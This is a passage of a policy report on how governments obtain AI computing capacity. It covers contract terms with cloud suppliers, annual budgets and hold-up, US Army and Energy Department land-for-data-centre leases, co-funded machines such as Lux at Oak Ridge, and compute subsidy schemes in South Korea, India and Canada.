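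Suspension terms matter more to a government than to most customers because military and intelligence work may breach an acceptable use policy written for companies. Providers usually reserve the right to cut off a customer that breaks such a policy or fails to pay, and CoreWeave's policy is an exhibit to its agreement with OpenAI. The government can ask for notice, a named official to contact, and a term limiting any suspension to the offending job. It should also fix the version of each policy in the contract. CoreWeave's agreement with Meta attaches the current version of the maintenance policy but also refers to a web page, which leaves room for argument about later changes.

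Exit rights can make the firm commitment in a contract much smaller than its total value. Reflection, an American AI startup, is to pay SpaceX's AI division $150 million a month from July 2026 through 2029, or $6.3 billion in total. But either side can leave on 90 days' notice after the first three months, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026), so the firm commitment is only about $900 million. If SpaceX gave notice, 90 days would be barely long enough to finish the example run on 12,900 chips. A government would do better with a long notice period for the supplier and a short one for itself, though it would have to pay for the difference. AWS sets exit charges case by case, and before a customer cancels a committed reservation, it quotes how many machines will still incur charges and when those charges will end.

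Damages rarely cover the customer's loss from an outage. Providers commonly offer a refund or a credit against the next bill. If a cluster of 2,304 chips is down for a week, the fees at $4.30 per chip-hour come to about $1.7 million, while the loss at the illustrative $40 per chip-hour is about $15 million. The parties can agree on a larger sum in advance, but the supplier will raise its price to match. If there is no other cluster to rent, the customer can't use the payment to continue training, so a duty to provide replacement capacity elsewhere may be worth more than a larger payment.

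A US agency buying compute must add terms to the contract, because federal procurement rules apply when the government is a data centre's end customer (Doran, Morton and colleagues, 2026, *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land*). These terms typically include security controls, incident reports and audit rights, and a supplier that makes a false certification risks fraud liability or a ban on federal work. A supplier with plenty of commercial customers may decide that a government contract is not worth these obligations.

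### Annual budgets and multi-year commitments

Suppliers typically borrow to buy chips and want contracts long enough to repay the loans. In December 2026, Stevens quoted Archera's chief executive, Aran Khanna, as saying that a customer has to commit for two years and pay 25 to 30 percent up front to get B300s. Khanna sells insurance against such commitments, so he has a reason to stress how harsh they are, but Axe Compute's prepayments are consistent with his account.

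The US government finds these terms hard to accept. Congress funds most of agencies' running costs one year at a time, and the Antideficiency Act forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not appropriated. Agencies therefore tend to buy services for one year, with options to renew for up to four more. Only the agency can exercise the options, so the supplier can count on only the first year. Federal contracts also normally let the government terminate them for its own convenience. If it does, it pays for the work done and the reasonable costs of stopping, but not for the profit the supplier expected from the remaining years.

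Federal limits on advance payment are a further obstacle. For commercial purchases, the law generally caps payment before any work begins at 15 percent of the price. On a contract the size of Axe Compute's $260 million deal, the cap would be $39 million, whereas Khanna's terms would require $65 million to $78 million up front.

The supplier can charge more to cover the risk of non-renewal. Suppose a supplier would accept $4.30 per chip-hour for a firm three-year contract, but the government signs for one year at a time, with an 80 percent chance of renewing each year. If the supplier can rent the machines to someone else at $2.15 after a non-renewal, it needs about $4.80 from the government to earn the same expected income, ignoring interest. If nobody else can use the machines, it needs about $5.30. Many agencies would consider these premiums, 11 and 23 percent, a fair price for the freedom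 to leave. The supplier's lender may still refuse, because it cares more about the worst case than the average.

Congress has authorised agencies to sign contracts of up to five years under certain conditions, and an agency can set aside money to cover the cost of cancelling. Congress can also appropriate money that stays available until the agency spends it. A large contractor can sign a long lease and sell the capacity to the agency year by year, but it will charge for the risk that the agency does not renew. Other countries can commit for longer. British government departments, for example, signed contracts of 25 to 30 years for privately financed hospitals and schools. Some of those buildings became a burden long before the payments ended, and the risk is greater with accelerators because they lose their usefulness far sooner than hospitals do.

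### Hold-up

Even a carefully written contract will leave things out, because nobody can specify in 2026 what a cluster should look like in 2030. Economists call such contracts incomplete. They are a problem when one side has made investments that are worth little outside the relationship. The other side knows its partner cannot easily leave and can demand better terms, which is known as hold-up.

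The economist Oliver Williamson described how a competitive market turns into a relationship between two parties once a contract begins. Before signing, a government may have five bidders. Two years later, it has moved its data, trained its staff, tuned its software to the supplier's machines and had the site accredited for secret work. If moving elsewhere would cost $30 million in delay and repeated work, that is about $1.50 per chip-hour on 2,304 chips over a year. The supplier can raise its renewal price by almost that much before the government would save money by leaving.

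The supplier also takes a risk when it builds a data centre for top-secret work, because few customers other than the government can use it and the government can press for a lower price once the supplier has spent the money. A supplier that expects this will build less, build later or ask for a firm commitment first. Paul Joskow found in a 1987 study of American coal contracts that mines and power stations signed longer contracts when they depended more on each other. The same logic suggests short contracts for standard machines in ordinary data centres and long ones for facilities that only a government can use, where annual budgets do the most harm.

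*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) addresses the related question of when a government should provide a service itself rather than hire a contractor. In its model, a manager can put effort e into cutting costs and effort i into improving quality, and the parties cannot write either into the contract in advance. Cost-cutting saves c(e) but does damage b(e), and improvement is worth β(i). If each unit of effort costs 1, the outcome is best for society when c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1.

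A private contractor keeps all the savings and ignores the damage, so it cuts costs too far, to the point where c′(e) = 1. It has to bargain with the government to be paid for an improvement and gets half the gain, so it makes too few improvements, stopping when ½β′(i) = 1. A public employee needs approval for both kinds of change and gets a smaller share of the benefit, so makes even fewer improvements but does not cut costs at the public's expense. Contracting therefore works well when hidden cost-cutting does little damage and innovation matters a lot. Hart and colleagues thought prisons were a poor candidate because a contractor can save money on guards in ways that lead to violence.

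Ordinary training capacity is a much better candidate for contracting out than prisons. The customer can count chips, measure their speed and log every outage, so the supplier has few ways to save money unnoticed. Each generation of chips and cooling also brings large gains, which makes innovation very valuable. Security is more like the prison case, because a supplier can save money by hiring less careful administrators or putting off checks, and the government may not find out until someone has stolen the model weights. The theory therefore favours renting for most research, but less strongly as the work becomes more secret. It provides no threshold of secrecy above which owning is better, and a government may also run its own machines badly.

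The government can take some precautions cheaply before signing that would be expensive afterwards. It can fix the renewal price, keep copies of its data and partly trained models elsewhere, use software that runs on more than one kind of chip, and give a second supplier enough work to stay ready to take over.

### Amazon's build-out for the US government

In November 2025, Amazon announced an investment of up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for US government customers. It plans to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across AWS's GovCloud, Secret and Top Secret regions. That would run about 460,000 accelerators at the power per chip that Epoch AI calculated for Colossus 2, and is about two-thirds of the power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. A government could run many jobs of 10^26 operations on that much capacity, but the regions are separate, so it would not form a single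 cluster.

The money is Amazon's own, and "up to" makes the figure a maximum. The company named no minimum investment and no date for reaching the full 1.3 gigawatts. Deseret News reported that month that Amazon also had not disclosed the sites, the power sources or the spending period. In mid-2026, Dave Levy, the head of AWS's public-sector business, still called 1.3 gigawatts "the goal", according to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026).

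The capacity Amazon plans to build is to be open to existing and future government customers, who can order it through contracts such as C2E, for the intelligence agencies, and the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, for the Defense Department. Amazon did not announce a purchase commitment by any agency or a guaranteed share for any of them. The contracts make ordering easier but do not reserve machines. The defence contract has a $9 billion ceiling shared among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and the department owes significant sums only when it places orders. An agency gets a right to particular capacity only when it signs for a stated quantity and date.

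Amazon therefore bears most of the risk of idle time, which probably explains the cautious wording. It can sell spare GovCloud capacity to regulated companies, and in 2026 it opened a Secret cloud for defence contractors. Top Secret capacity has far fewer possible buyers. Hold-up theory predicts that Amazon will build it in stages as orders come in, unless the government commits first.

Amazon says intelligence agencies can earn up to $1 billion in credits through October 2030 for moving work to AWS under their existing contract, and it presents the scheme as a way out of lock-in to older systems. The credits lower the cost of leaving those systems, but each transfer makes it more expensive to leave AWS later, particularly if an agency adapts its software to Amazon's Trainium chips. An agency should therefore negotiate its renewal terms before it takes the credits.

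In June 2026, agencies gained access to the reservable blocks in GovCloud, though only on standard machines and not on UltraServers. In August, Amazon and Nvidia said they planned to install 100,000 GPUs for government work classified Secret or above. At Colossus 2's power per chip, those GPUs would use about 280 megawatts, a little over a fifth of the 1.3 gigawatts. The announcement didn't include a delivery date.

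In late October, AWS (2026) still described the investment as up to $50 billion. It also invited agencies and national laboratories to a session in Chicago on November 17 about how to reserve capacity in its new supercomputing "pods". None of these announcements gave the number of megawatts in service. The pod reservations could give agencies their first firm claim on the new machines, depending on how many chips an agency can book, how far ahead it can book them, and what Amazon owes if it delivers them late.

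## Public land and power in exchange for computing capacity

A government that cannot commit cash for several years can instead offer developers land, help with permits or access to power, and take part of its return in computing capacity. Military bases and national laboratories have large areas of unused land, and developers are short of sites where they can build quickly and get enough electricity.

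### How the exchange works

The agency chooses the land, publishes its terms and invites bids. It then negotiates with the developer it prefers while officials review the environmental effects. The developer raises the money, builds and runs the data centre, finds commercial customers for it, and bears the loss if they don't come. In return, the state can receive rent, services such as backup electricity, or a share of the capacity.

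The US armed forces use enhanced use leases, which are long leases of land that a base is not using but wants to keep. Under 10 U.S.C. § 2667, the tenant must pay at least the fair market value of the lease, in cash or in kind. Payment in kind can include services related to activities on the leased land, which seems broad enough to cover computing. Cash is less useful for getting computing capacity, because the law directs it to things like repairs, construction and utilities, so a base can't simply spend it on accelerators.

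When a US agency accepts computing capacity as rent for public land, it doesn't need an annual appropriation to pay for that capacity. This avoids the budget problem that makes long contracts to rent computing capacity awkward for agencies. The drawback is that Congress has fewer occasions to ask whether the capacity is worth having.

The same statute normally limits leases to five years and lets the military revoke them at any time. The department can waive both rules if it finds that doing so promotes national defence or the public interest. A developer borrowing billions of dollars will almost certainly insist on both waivers.

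### The Army's plans for Fort Bliss and Dugway

In January 2026 the US Army offered land at Fort Bliss and Fort Hood in Texas, Fort Bragg in North Carolina and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. SamSearch's *Enhanced Use Lease for Commercial Data Centers* (2026) reproduces the notice. The Army proposed 50-year leases, required projects to be viable without any contribution from it, and said its objective was to maximise its financial return. It doesn't ask for computing capacity in the main text of the notice, though the attached sample lease and business agreement may contain such a term. Bidders had nine days to respond, but the Army later extended the deadline to February 23, according to SAM Daily's *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (2026).

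In March 2026, the Army announced that it had conditionally selected the investment firm Carlyle for about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss and the data centre company CyrusOne for about 1,201 acres at Dugway (U.S. Army, *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*, 2026). Each company would finance, build, run and eventually dismantle its data centre at no upfront cost to taxpayers. The Army expected the Fort Bliss centre to begin operating in fiscal year 2027, which ends in September 2027, and the Dugway centre two years later.

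The Army has probably not signed either lease. Officials told The Texas Tribune (2026) in April that they had no definitive agreement with Carlyle. Escobar (2026), who represents El Paso in Congress, referred in a May 21 letter to a term sheet that the two sides had not yet signed. J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026) still described both selections as conditional in late November. In These Times' *Enlisting the Army in the AI Boom*, published in December, states that Carlyle has leased the land at Fort Bliss, but it relies on another reporter's account, and the Army's statements don't confirm that.

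The size of the Army's share is also unclear. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Army would receive a dedicated portion of each data centre's computing power in exchange for the lease, and Bisnow's *Army Taps KKR And Carlyle For $4B Of Data Centers* described it as a percentage of capacity, but neither gave a number. According to The Texas Tribune, Carlyle plans to use most of the Fort Bliss capacity for its own business, while the military would have a more secure portion. That would put the Army's share there below half.

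The Army initially wants about 100 megawatts of computing at Fort Bliss. At the power per chip that Epoch AI calculated for Colossus 2, that would run about 35,000 accelerators. A 10 percent share would be 3,500 accelerators, enough to finish the example run of 10^26 operations in about 11 months at the useful speed assumed earlier. A 1 percent share would be 350, fewer than an agency can already book in a single AWS block.

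The share probably doesn't include any chips. "Computing power" suggests working accelerators, but data centre companies often use "capacity" to mean megawatts of powered and cooled space. CyrusOne usually rents such space to customers who bring their own servers, and it can't promise the Army a share of those servers unless the customers agree.

The reported cost also suggests that the first phase doesn't include accelerators. Bisnow, citing the Financial Times, put each project at $2 billion. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. On those figures, 100 megawatts would cost $5 billion to $6 billion with Nvidia's products and about $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion without them. This is only an inference, and the published figure may cover just part of the investment.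 But if the first phase does exclude accelerators, the Army would still have to spend about $350 million to fill 10 megawatts with Nvidia hardware, or pay a cloud operator to do it.

### Power first in the November 2026 offer

The Army's next two rounds focused much more on electricity. In June it invited bids for power plants, and by September it had conditionally chosen three developers for six bases (Patel, 2026, *Army Selects Three Developers for Commercial Power Projects at Six Installations*). In November it offered land at nine bases for power plants, with data centres as an optional addition. The nine include Fort Hood and Fort Bragg, for which the Army had announced no data centre developer in March.

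The Army will accept bids to build a power plant, with or without a data centre, but not a data centre alone. The leases are to run for 25 years, with a possible extension, according to *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026). If the grid fails, the developer must restore electricity to the base within an hour and maintain it for at least 14 days. That would only partly meet new Pentagon rules, which Cook reports will require most bases to be able to run independently for at least three months.

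Neither Cook nor J News Network, which describes the requirements in more detail, mentions any computing capacity for the Army. Federal News Network's *Army offers its land to private companies for power plants, data centers* (2026) also describes energy resilience as what the Army wants in return. The Army's stated first preference is for isolated data centre campuses built to ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' standard for rooms that hold their most sensitive material, and its second is for large AI facilities. A company that builds to this standard presumably expects government customers, but the standard doesn't entitle the Army to any of the space.

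In October 2025 the U.S. Air Force offered land at five bases for AI data centres. Its *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the centres will mainly serve commercial customers. The Air Force does not require or guarantee any use of them by its own units. A unit that wanted capacity would negotiate an agreement separate from the lease.

| Offer | Length of lease | Main return to the military | Computing capacity for the military |
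|---|---|---|---|
| Army, January 2026, four bases | 50 years | Rent in cash or in kind | None in the notice's main text; press reports later described a share |
| Army, November 2026, nine bases | 25 years, with possible extension | Backup power for the base | None reported |
| Air Force, October 2025, five bases | Long-term | Rent in cash or in kind, and first refusal on a developer's dedicated power in an outage | Neither required nor guaranteed |

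### The Energy Department's sites

The US Department of Energy has offered land at four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Doran and colleagues explain that its power to lease comes from the Atomic Energy Act and the law that set up the department, rather than § 2667, because it originally acquired much of this land for nuclear work. That history is part of the sites' appeal, since several have room for new reactors.

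Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm, describes the terms for Idaho. After a planning phase, the developer would have one to two years to build the site and would then run it for ten years or more under an initial lease. The department would review the project before any renewal. The department also encourages bidders to generate their own power, for example with advanced reactors. A ten-year term is much closer to the equipment's working life than the Army's 50 years, but it may be too short for a developer that also has to pay for a reactor.

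A lease at one of these sites doesn't by itself give the neighbouring laboratory any machine time. To get it, the department must either take capacity as part of the rent or buy it from the data centre under a separate contract, which is subject to procurement rules. Whether the department secures capacity would matter even more at Portsmouth in Ohio, a former uranium enrichment site that isn't one of the four. The developer SB Energy has proposed a 10-gigawatt campus on and around it, according to J News Network. At Colossus 2's power per chip, 1 percent of that campus would run about 35,000 accelerators, as many as the first phase at Fort Bliss.

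### Special Compute Zones

The state can also ask for security instead of capacity. In 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed Special Compute Zones, where federal agencies would speed up permits and help with power for companies building clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. In return, the companies would commit to strong protection for their model weights.

The economic case for zones where companies get permits in exchange for stronger security is quite good. A company that loses its model weights to a foreign intelligence service suffers only part of the harm, so it will probably spend less on security than the country would want. Permits cost the government little and are worth a great deal to the company. The state wouldn't get any chip-hours, but it could move sensitive work to a cluster in such a zone faster than to an ordinary one.

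A weakness of this exchange is that the government gives most of what it has to offer before the data centre opens, while the company must maintain security for as long as the site runs. Once a 5-gigawatt cluster is working, few officials will want to shut it down over a failed inspection. The government would have more leverage if it granted permits and power in stages, each depending on an audit.

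Recent policy has also weakened the government's position. President Biden's executive order of January 2025 required developers leasing federal land for AI data centres to meet conditions on security and clean power. President Trump revoked it in July 2025 and ordered faster permits for large data centres without a comparable security condition. Developers have less reason to accept expensive security requirements if they can get permits without them.

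### Whether the land is worth the capacity

Rent from the land alone would buy very little computing. If desert land outside El Paso were worth $50,000 an acre and a landlord expected 7 percent of that value each year, the 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss would earn about $4.8 million a year. The other two rows in the table show what the developer would give up each year if the Army had 10 percent of a 100-megawatt data centre. These figures assume that powered space rents for $150 per kilowatt per month and accelerators rent at Axe Compute's three-year price of about $4.30 an hour.

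| Annual return | Approximate value |
|---|---|
| Market rent for 1,384 acres | $4.8 million |
| 10 megawatts of powered space, without chips or electricity | $18 million |
| 3,500 working accelerators | $132 million |

The land would have to be worth about $186,000 an acre to cover the powered space and almost $1.4 million an acre to cover the accelerators. The first price is conceivable for a site with good power and permits, but the second is a price for land in the most expensive data centre markets, and this site is in the desert. If the Army gets only the value of the bare land, its rent would pay for about 130 accelerators. This is another reason to doubt that Carlyle would provide many working accelerators as rent.

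A developer may still pay well above the land's value if building on a base lets it open sooner. At the same assumed rent, 100 megawatts of powered space earns $15 million a month, about as much as three years of rent on the land. Bases also have fences, guards and a lot of empty space. Appraisers should try to include the value of these advantages, because the Army would give most of it away by accepting the price of ordinary desert.

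But building on federal land may not be faster. Doran and colleagues conclude that it could be too slow to keep up with the industry's growth, because developers still need state and federal approvals for both the data centre and its power plant, and agencies have to weigh their own missions and the interests of nearby communities and tribes. The plans for Fort Bliss and Dugway also require developers to provide their own power and water, so the Army is offering land but not power, the scarcest input.

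### Local opposition

At Fort Bliss, opponents object mainly to the project's size and location. The Army's plan calls for 3 gigawatts by 2029, slightly more than the 2.9 gigawatts El Paso Electric can generate in total, according to The Texas Tribune. Army officials think gas turbines are the most likely power source. They promise that the site will be "water neutral", but as of April they hadn't explained how, and the Army rates the area's water risk as extremely high in its bidding documents.

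Escobar accepts that the Army has met residents but thinks it had already made the main decisions by then. In her letter, she asks the Army to move the site away from homes, and she doubts that a base larger than Rhode Island has no better location. She also found that the Army had not finished assessing terrorism and other physical threats. This delay ought to worry the Army as much as the neighbours, since protection is one of the Army's reasons for putting servers on a base.

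The Skull Valley Band of Goshute Indians, which has 134 enrolled members, opposes the Dugway project and fears for its only source of water. According to KSL's *Goshute Indian tribe voices opposition to U.S. Army data center proposal*, the tribe estimates that the data centre will use 500 megawatts and discharge up to 250,000 gallons of salty wastewater a day. The Army has said only that it will design the water and power systems to limit the strain on public utilities.

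Projects on military bases can still be delayed, even though local governments have less control over a base than over private land. A power plant needs air permits, a pipeline or grid connection may cross private land, and opponents can challenge the environmental review in court. Opponents also have public support. According to In These Times, voters approved 46 of the 47 ballot measures restricting data centres in the 2026 midterm elections. A government that counts on capacity from a base by a certain date should also have a rental contract in case the project is late.

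### Long leases and short-lived chips

If the operator replaces its accelerators every five years, a 50-year lease will span ten sets of them and a 25-year lease will span five. How the lease defines the state's share therefore matters more than the share's initial size. Suppose the Army had a right to 3,500 accelerators of the 2027 type, and the speed of new chips doubled every two and a half years. By 2037, those accelerators would do the work of about 220 new ones.

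A share set in megawatts would hold its value better because the Army could install newer chips in the same space, but it would have to pay for each new set. A percentage of the operator's installed machines would stay current without further payments, as long as the operator kept investing. If the commercial tenants left and nobody replaced their machines, the Army would have a percentage of an ageing cluster. The lease could combine the two by giving the Army a percentage of the installed machines and a right to the same percentage of the power if the operator stops replacing them. It would also need to specify who has priority when the site is full, which the published terms for Fort Bliss don't settle.

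The 25-year term in the November offer suits power plants, which last for decades, and gives the Army an earlier chance to renegotiate. But no one can predict the Army's computing needs that far ahead. Reviewing the share every five years would help, though lenders would want limits on how much it could change.

Both the January and November terms require the tenant to restore the land to its earlier condition before the lease expires. This protects the base from being left with an obsolete building, but it means that after decades of rent the Army will have no computing facility of its own from the deal. Restoration also depends on the tenant being able to pay for it. If a developer went bankrupt in the 2040s, the Army could have to clear more than a thousand acres of buildings and turbines itself, unless it had required a bond or a parent company's guarantee at the start.

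## Co-funded machines and subsidised access to private suppliers

A government that contributes only land has a weak claim to the chips on it. It can get a clearer claim by putting money into computing. It can pay for a machine jointly with a company and divide the computing time, or it can leave ownership to companies and pay part of approved users' bills or part of the cost of building the machines.

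### How to divide a shared machine

The state's yearly capacity on a shared machine is

chip-hours = f × N × 8,760 × a

where f is the state's share, N is the number of chips, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and a is the fraction of those hours that users can actually book. A half share of 4,000 chips that are bookable 80 percent of the time comes to about 14 million chip-hours a year.

The partners can divide the machine by space or by time. If they divide it by space, the state always has a fraction f of the N chips, so a job of W chip-hours takes W ÷ (f × N) hours. If they take turns on the whole machine, the same job takes only W ÷ N hours, but the state may have to wait for its turn. The state gets the same number of chip-hours per year either way. Taking turns suits a big training run, while a fixed part of the machine suits experiments and services that run all the time.

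Taking turns wastes some capacity, because the operator has to clear the machine before a job can use all of it. Suppose ordinary jobs last up to 24 hours and finish at random times. Each chip sits idle for about 12 hours on average while the last jobs finish. Clearing the machine every week would waste about 7 percent of its time, though clearing it once a year would waste almost none.

The simplest way to set f is to match each partner's share of the costs, including electricity, staff and the building. But a partner may accept less time than it paid for because it gets something else from the deal, such as a place to test its products.

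### Lux at Oak Ridge

Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, is the clearest example of a shared machine. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025) presented it as the first of a new kind of partnership, in which the department and companies both invest and share the computing power. The same announcement also covered Discovery, a larger machine that the department is buying from HPE through an ordinary competitive procurement.

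Lux has more than 4,000 AMD MI355X accelerators in over 500 servers, or nodes. According to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which runs it for the department, Lux provides 3.5 million node-hours a year. Half are for the Genesis Mission, the government's programme to speed up science with AI, and the rest are for paying public and private partners and AMD's own development and testing. With eight accelerators per node, each half is about 14 million chip-hours.

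A partner must buy at least 175,000 node-hours over six months, or 1.4 million chip-hours, which would cost about $6 million at Axe Compute's three-year price. Lux's price depends on the department's rate for users of its facilities. The paid half has room for only five purchases of this size at a time, before AMD takes any hours for itself. Partners buy hours rather than a fixed set of nodes, so they can use anything from a single node to nearly the whole machine.

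Accounts differ on who paid for Lux. The Department of Energy describes joint investment, while Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Department of Energy and AMD cut a $1 billion deal*, which relies on a Reuters report, says the laboratory hosts the machines and the companies pay for the hardware and software. The department put total public and private investment in Lux and Discovery at more than $1 billion. When Zhang (2025) asked for the split for *DOE to Build Nine New Supercomputers at National Labs*, the laboratories' spokespeople gave no details.

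If Reuters's report is correct, the government got a very good deal. At the power per chip of xAI's Colossus 2, 4,000 accelerators would draw about 11 megawatts. The electricity would cost about $35 million over five years at an assumed $70 per megawatt-hour. Nvidia hardware drawing 11 megawatts would cost roughly $400 million on Jensen Huang's estimate. Even if AMD's hardware cost half as much, the government would get half the machine's time for well under half the cost. AMD may have thought the deal worthwhile because it gets a large machine to test its chips on, expert users, and a showcase against Nvidia. It was also selling the processors for Discovery to the same laboratory.

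It is also unclear who owns Lux, which the facility operates on the department's behalf. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, describes Lux as a "Dedicated Region" of Oracle's cloud, a product in which Oracle installs its equipment in a customer's building. If so, Oracle probably owns at least some of the hardware and could remove it when the partnership ends.

The department planned to have Lux working in early 2026. It opened in November (Amir, 2026, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*), about 13 months after the announcement. That is still faster than Discovery, which is due in 2028, but the comparison favours the partnership because Lux is smaller and uses chips that were already on sale.

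The Genesis half of Lux would need about two years to supply the 28 million chip-hours of the example run, and many projects will be competing for it. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reports that the programme chose its first 278 projects in July. If they shared this half equally, each would have the equivalent of six accelerators working all year. Microsoft is adding $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years, but at Axe Compute's price that would buy only about 9 million chip-hours, or about a third of the example run.

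Companies can use Lux through AMD's side of the arrangement. According to EconoTimes' *Arena Physica Plans Heaviside Training on AMD-Powered Lux* (2026), Arena Physica plans to train its next model of electromagnetic fields there with AMD but has not disclosed how much computing time it will have.

### Equinox and Solstice at Argonne

The department's far more ambitious partnership with Nvidia and Oracle calls for two machines at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois: Equinox, with 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, and Solstice, with 100,000. Investment and computing power were to be shared, but Argonne's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* gave no proportions. Oracle was also to provide some of its existing capacity immediately, so that researchers wouldn't have to wait for construction, but the announcement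 didn't include the amount.

At the useful speed assumed earlier, the example run would take about 116 days on all of Equinox and 12 days on all of Solstice. Solstice would therefore be frontier-scale. But NVIDIA says Solstice will include "industry investments and use cases", which suggests that the companies expect to use part of it themselves.

Solstice's private partners will probably want a large part of the machine. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* describes Solstice as a 200-megawatt system, which would cost $10 billion to $12 billion on Huang's estimate. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Advanced Scientific Computing Research FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests about $1.1 billion for the department's whole scientific computing programme. The Genesis partnerships belong to a different office, so that budget doesn't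 show what the department will pay for them, but it suggests that private partners would have to pay for most of Solstice unless Congress provides far more than it usually does for supercomputers.

Progress seems slow. The October 2025 announcement said construction of Equinox would begin immediately, with delivery in 2026. In mid-2026, Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still described both machines as in the planning stages. Equinox is to go into an existing building, so it could be installed quickly once the chips arrive, but it is too early for a government lab to schedule a training run on either machine.

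### South Korea's two approaches

South Korea first tried to create a national AI computing centre as a joint company, with public bodies holding 51 percent. The government also wanted the right to make the private partners buy back its shares. Nobody bid in either of the two rounds held in 2025. Companies would have had to run a commercial data centre under majority public control, with the risk of having to buy out the government's stake.

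The government then cut the public stake to less than 30 percent and dropped the buy-back right. That October, a consortium led by Samsung SDS and including Naver Cloud, Kakao and KT bid to build the centre in Haenam, in the south-west. The plan is for 15,000 accelerators by 2028 and 50,000 by 2030, at a cost of more than 2 trillion won (about $1.4 billion). The state gave up control to get a bidder, and its minority stake does not by itself give it any machine time. Without a separate promise of capacity, it could find that other users have taken all the computing time in a data centre it helped fund.

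The centre will open too late for the country's current AI projects, so the government also bought chips and paid private clouds to house them. A 2025 budget provided about 1.46 trillion won (roughly $1 billion), or about $80,000 per accelerator, including installation. NHN Cloud, Kakao and Naver Cloud took on 13,136 Nvidia accelerators between them. About 10,000 were for users the government chose, and the companies can use the rest in their own businesses.

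Under this arrangement the state owns the chips but does not operate them. It avoids building a data centre, which usually takes longer than buying chips. A cloud company has a reason to take part because it gets some of the capacity. However, the state bears the loss in value as the chips age, and moving them to another operator would be expensive. At the end of 2025, about seven months after the budget passed, the government invited universities and companies to apply. Its 2026 budget includes about 2.1 trillion won for another 15,000 accelerators.

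The purchase is split among three companies. NHN Cloud has the most accelerators, 7,656, which could finish the example run in about 150 days if they were all on one network and available to one user. In practice, one user would get fewer, since NHN keeps some for itself and the government has many users to serve.

### India's approved suppliers

The IndiaAI Mission, which India's cabinet approved in March 2024, set aside about ₹45.6 billion (roughly $500 million) for compute over five years. India does not buy the machines itself, and most of the mission's users get capacity from private suppliers at a discount.

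To become an approved supplier, a company had to meet technical and financial conditions and keep its machines in India. It then bid an hourly price for each type of accelerator it offered. The government took the lowest qualifying bid for each type and invited the other bidders to match it. Start-ups, researchers and public bodies can apply for access through an online portal. The government pays the supplier part of the lowest bid price, at most 40 percent for most users, and the approved user pays the rest.

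By late 2025, suppliers had offered 38,231 accelerators at an average subsidised price of about ₹65 ($0.70) an hour. With a 40 percent subsidy, the full price would be about ₹108 ($1.20), far below the $4.30 in Axe Compute's three-year contract. The gap is partly due to India's mix of chips, which includes older and weaker ones, and probably also to competition between bidders. In February 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the government would add another 20,000 accelerators.

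The 38,231 figure counts the chips suppliers have agreed to offer and is a poor guide to how many are used. If approved users had kept all those chips busy for a year, the 40 percent subsidy would have cost about ₹14.5 billion. The government's revised 2025–26 budget for the whole mission, including datasets, training and start-up funding, was only ₹8 billion, down from an original ₹20 billion. This suggests that subsidised users had far fewer than 38,000 chips at work, though it doesn't prove that demand was weak, because the chips arrived in stages and payments can lag.

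A government that pays only for hours used doesn't pay for idle chips, but a supplier with a better-paying customer has little reason to hold machines for a subsidised one. The matching rule makes this worse, because a company whose costs are above the lowest bid can join the list and then offer few machines or slow service. A government could require a minimum number of machines within a stated number of days and penalise suppliers that fail to deliver, but it would probably have to accept a higher price.

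India has also made some large allocations, including 4,096 H100s for six months to Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up, to build a national language model. The subsidy was about ₹990 million ($11 million). At 35 percent utilisation, the chips can perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in that time, a fifth of the example run. The government chose Sarvam in April 2025, and the company presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters in February 2026. The models are well behind the frontier, but they are a good result for $11 million of public money.

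### Canada's access fund

Canada subsidises companies that buy compute but does not fix the supplier's price. Its AI Compute Access Fund has up to C$300 million for small and medium-sized companies. The fund reimburses up to two-thirds of the cost of compute from Canadian suppliers and half the cost from foreign ones. It took applications in June and July 2025 for grants of C$100,000 to C$5 million.

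The different rates strongly favour Canadian suppliers. A company pays a third of a Canadian bill but half of a foreign one, so a Canadian supplier can charge 50 percent more and still cost its customer the same. This helps a young domestic industry, but part of the subsidy may go to higher prices rather than more computing.

How much of it does depends on how easily suppliers can add capacity. In the standard economic model, buyers keep a share of a small subsidy equal to

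e_s ÷ (e_s + e_d)

where e_s measures how strongly supply responds to price and e_d how strongly demand does. If e_s is 0.5 and e_d is 1, buyers get a third of the benefit and suppliers get the rest. Canadian companies can also buy from abroad, which limits what domestic suppliers can charge, but the limit is loose because of the different rates. India avoids the problem by fixing the price in advance, though at a low fixed price users may have to queue for chips instead.

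The maximum grant supports a compute bill of C$7.5 million, or about US$5.4 million. At Axe Compute's price, that buys about 1.3 million chip-hours, or 144 accelerators for a year. This is plenty for a start-up that adapts existing models, but less than 5 percent of what the example run needs. If Canada spent the whole fund on one customer at the two-thirds rate, it could subsidise two or three such runs, so the cap on grants keeps the scheme small.

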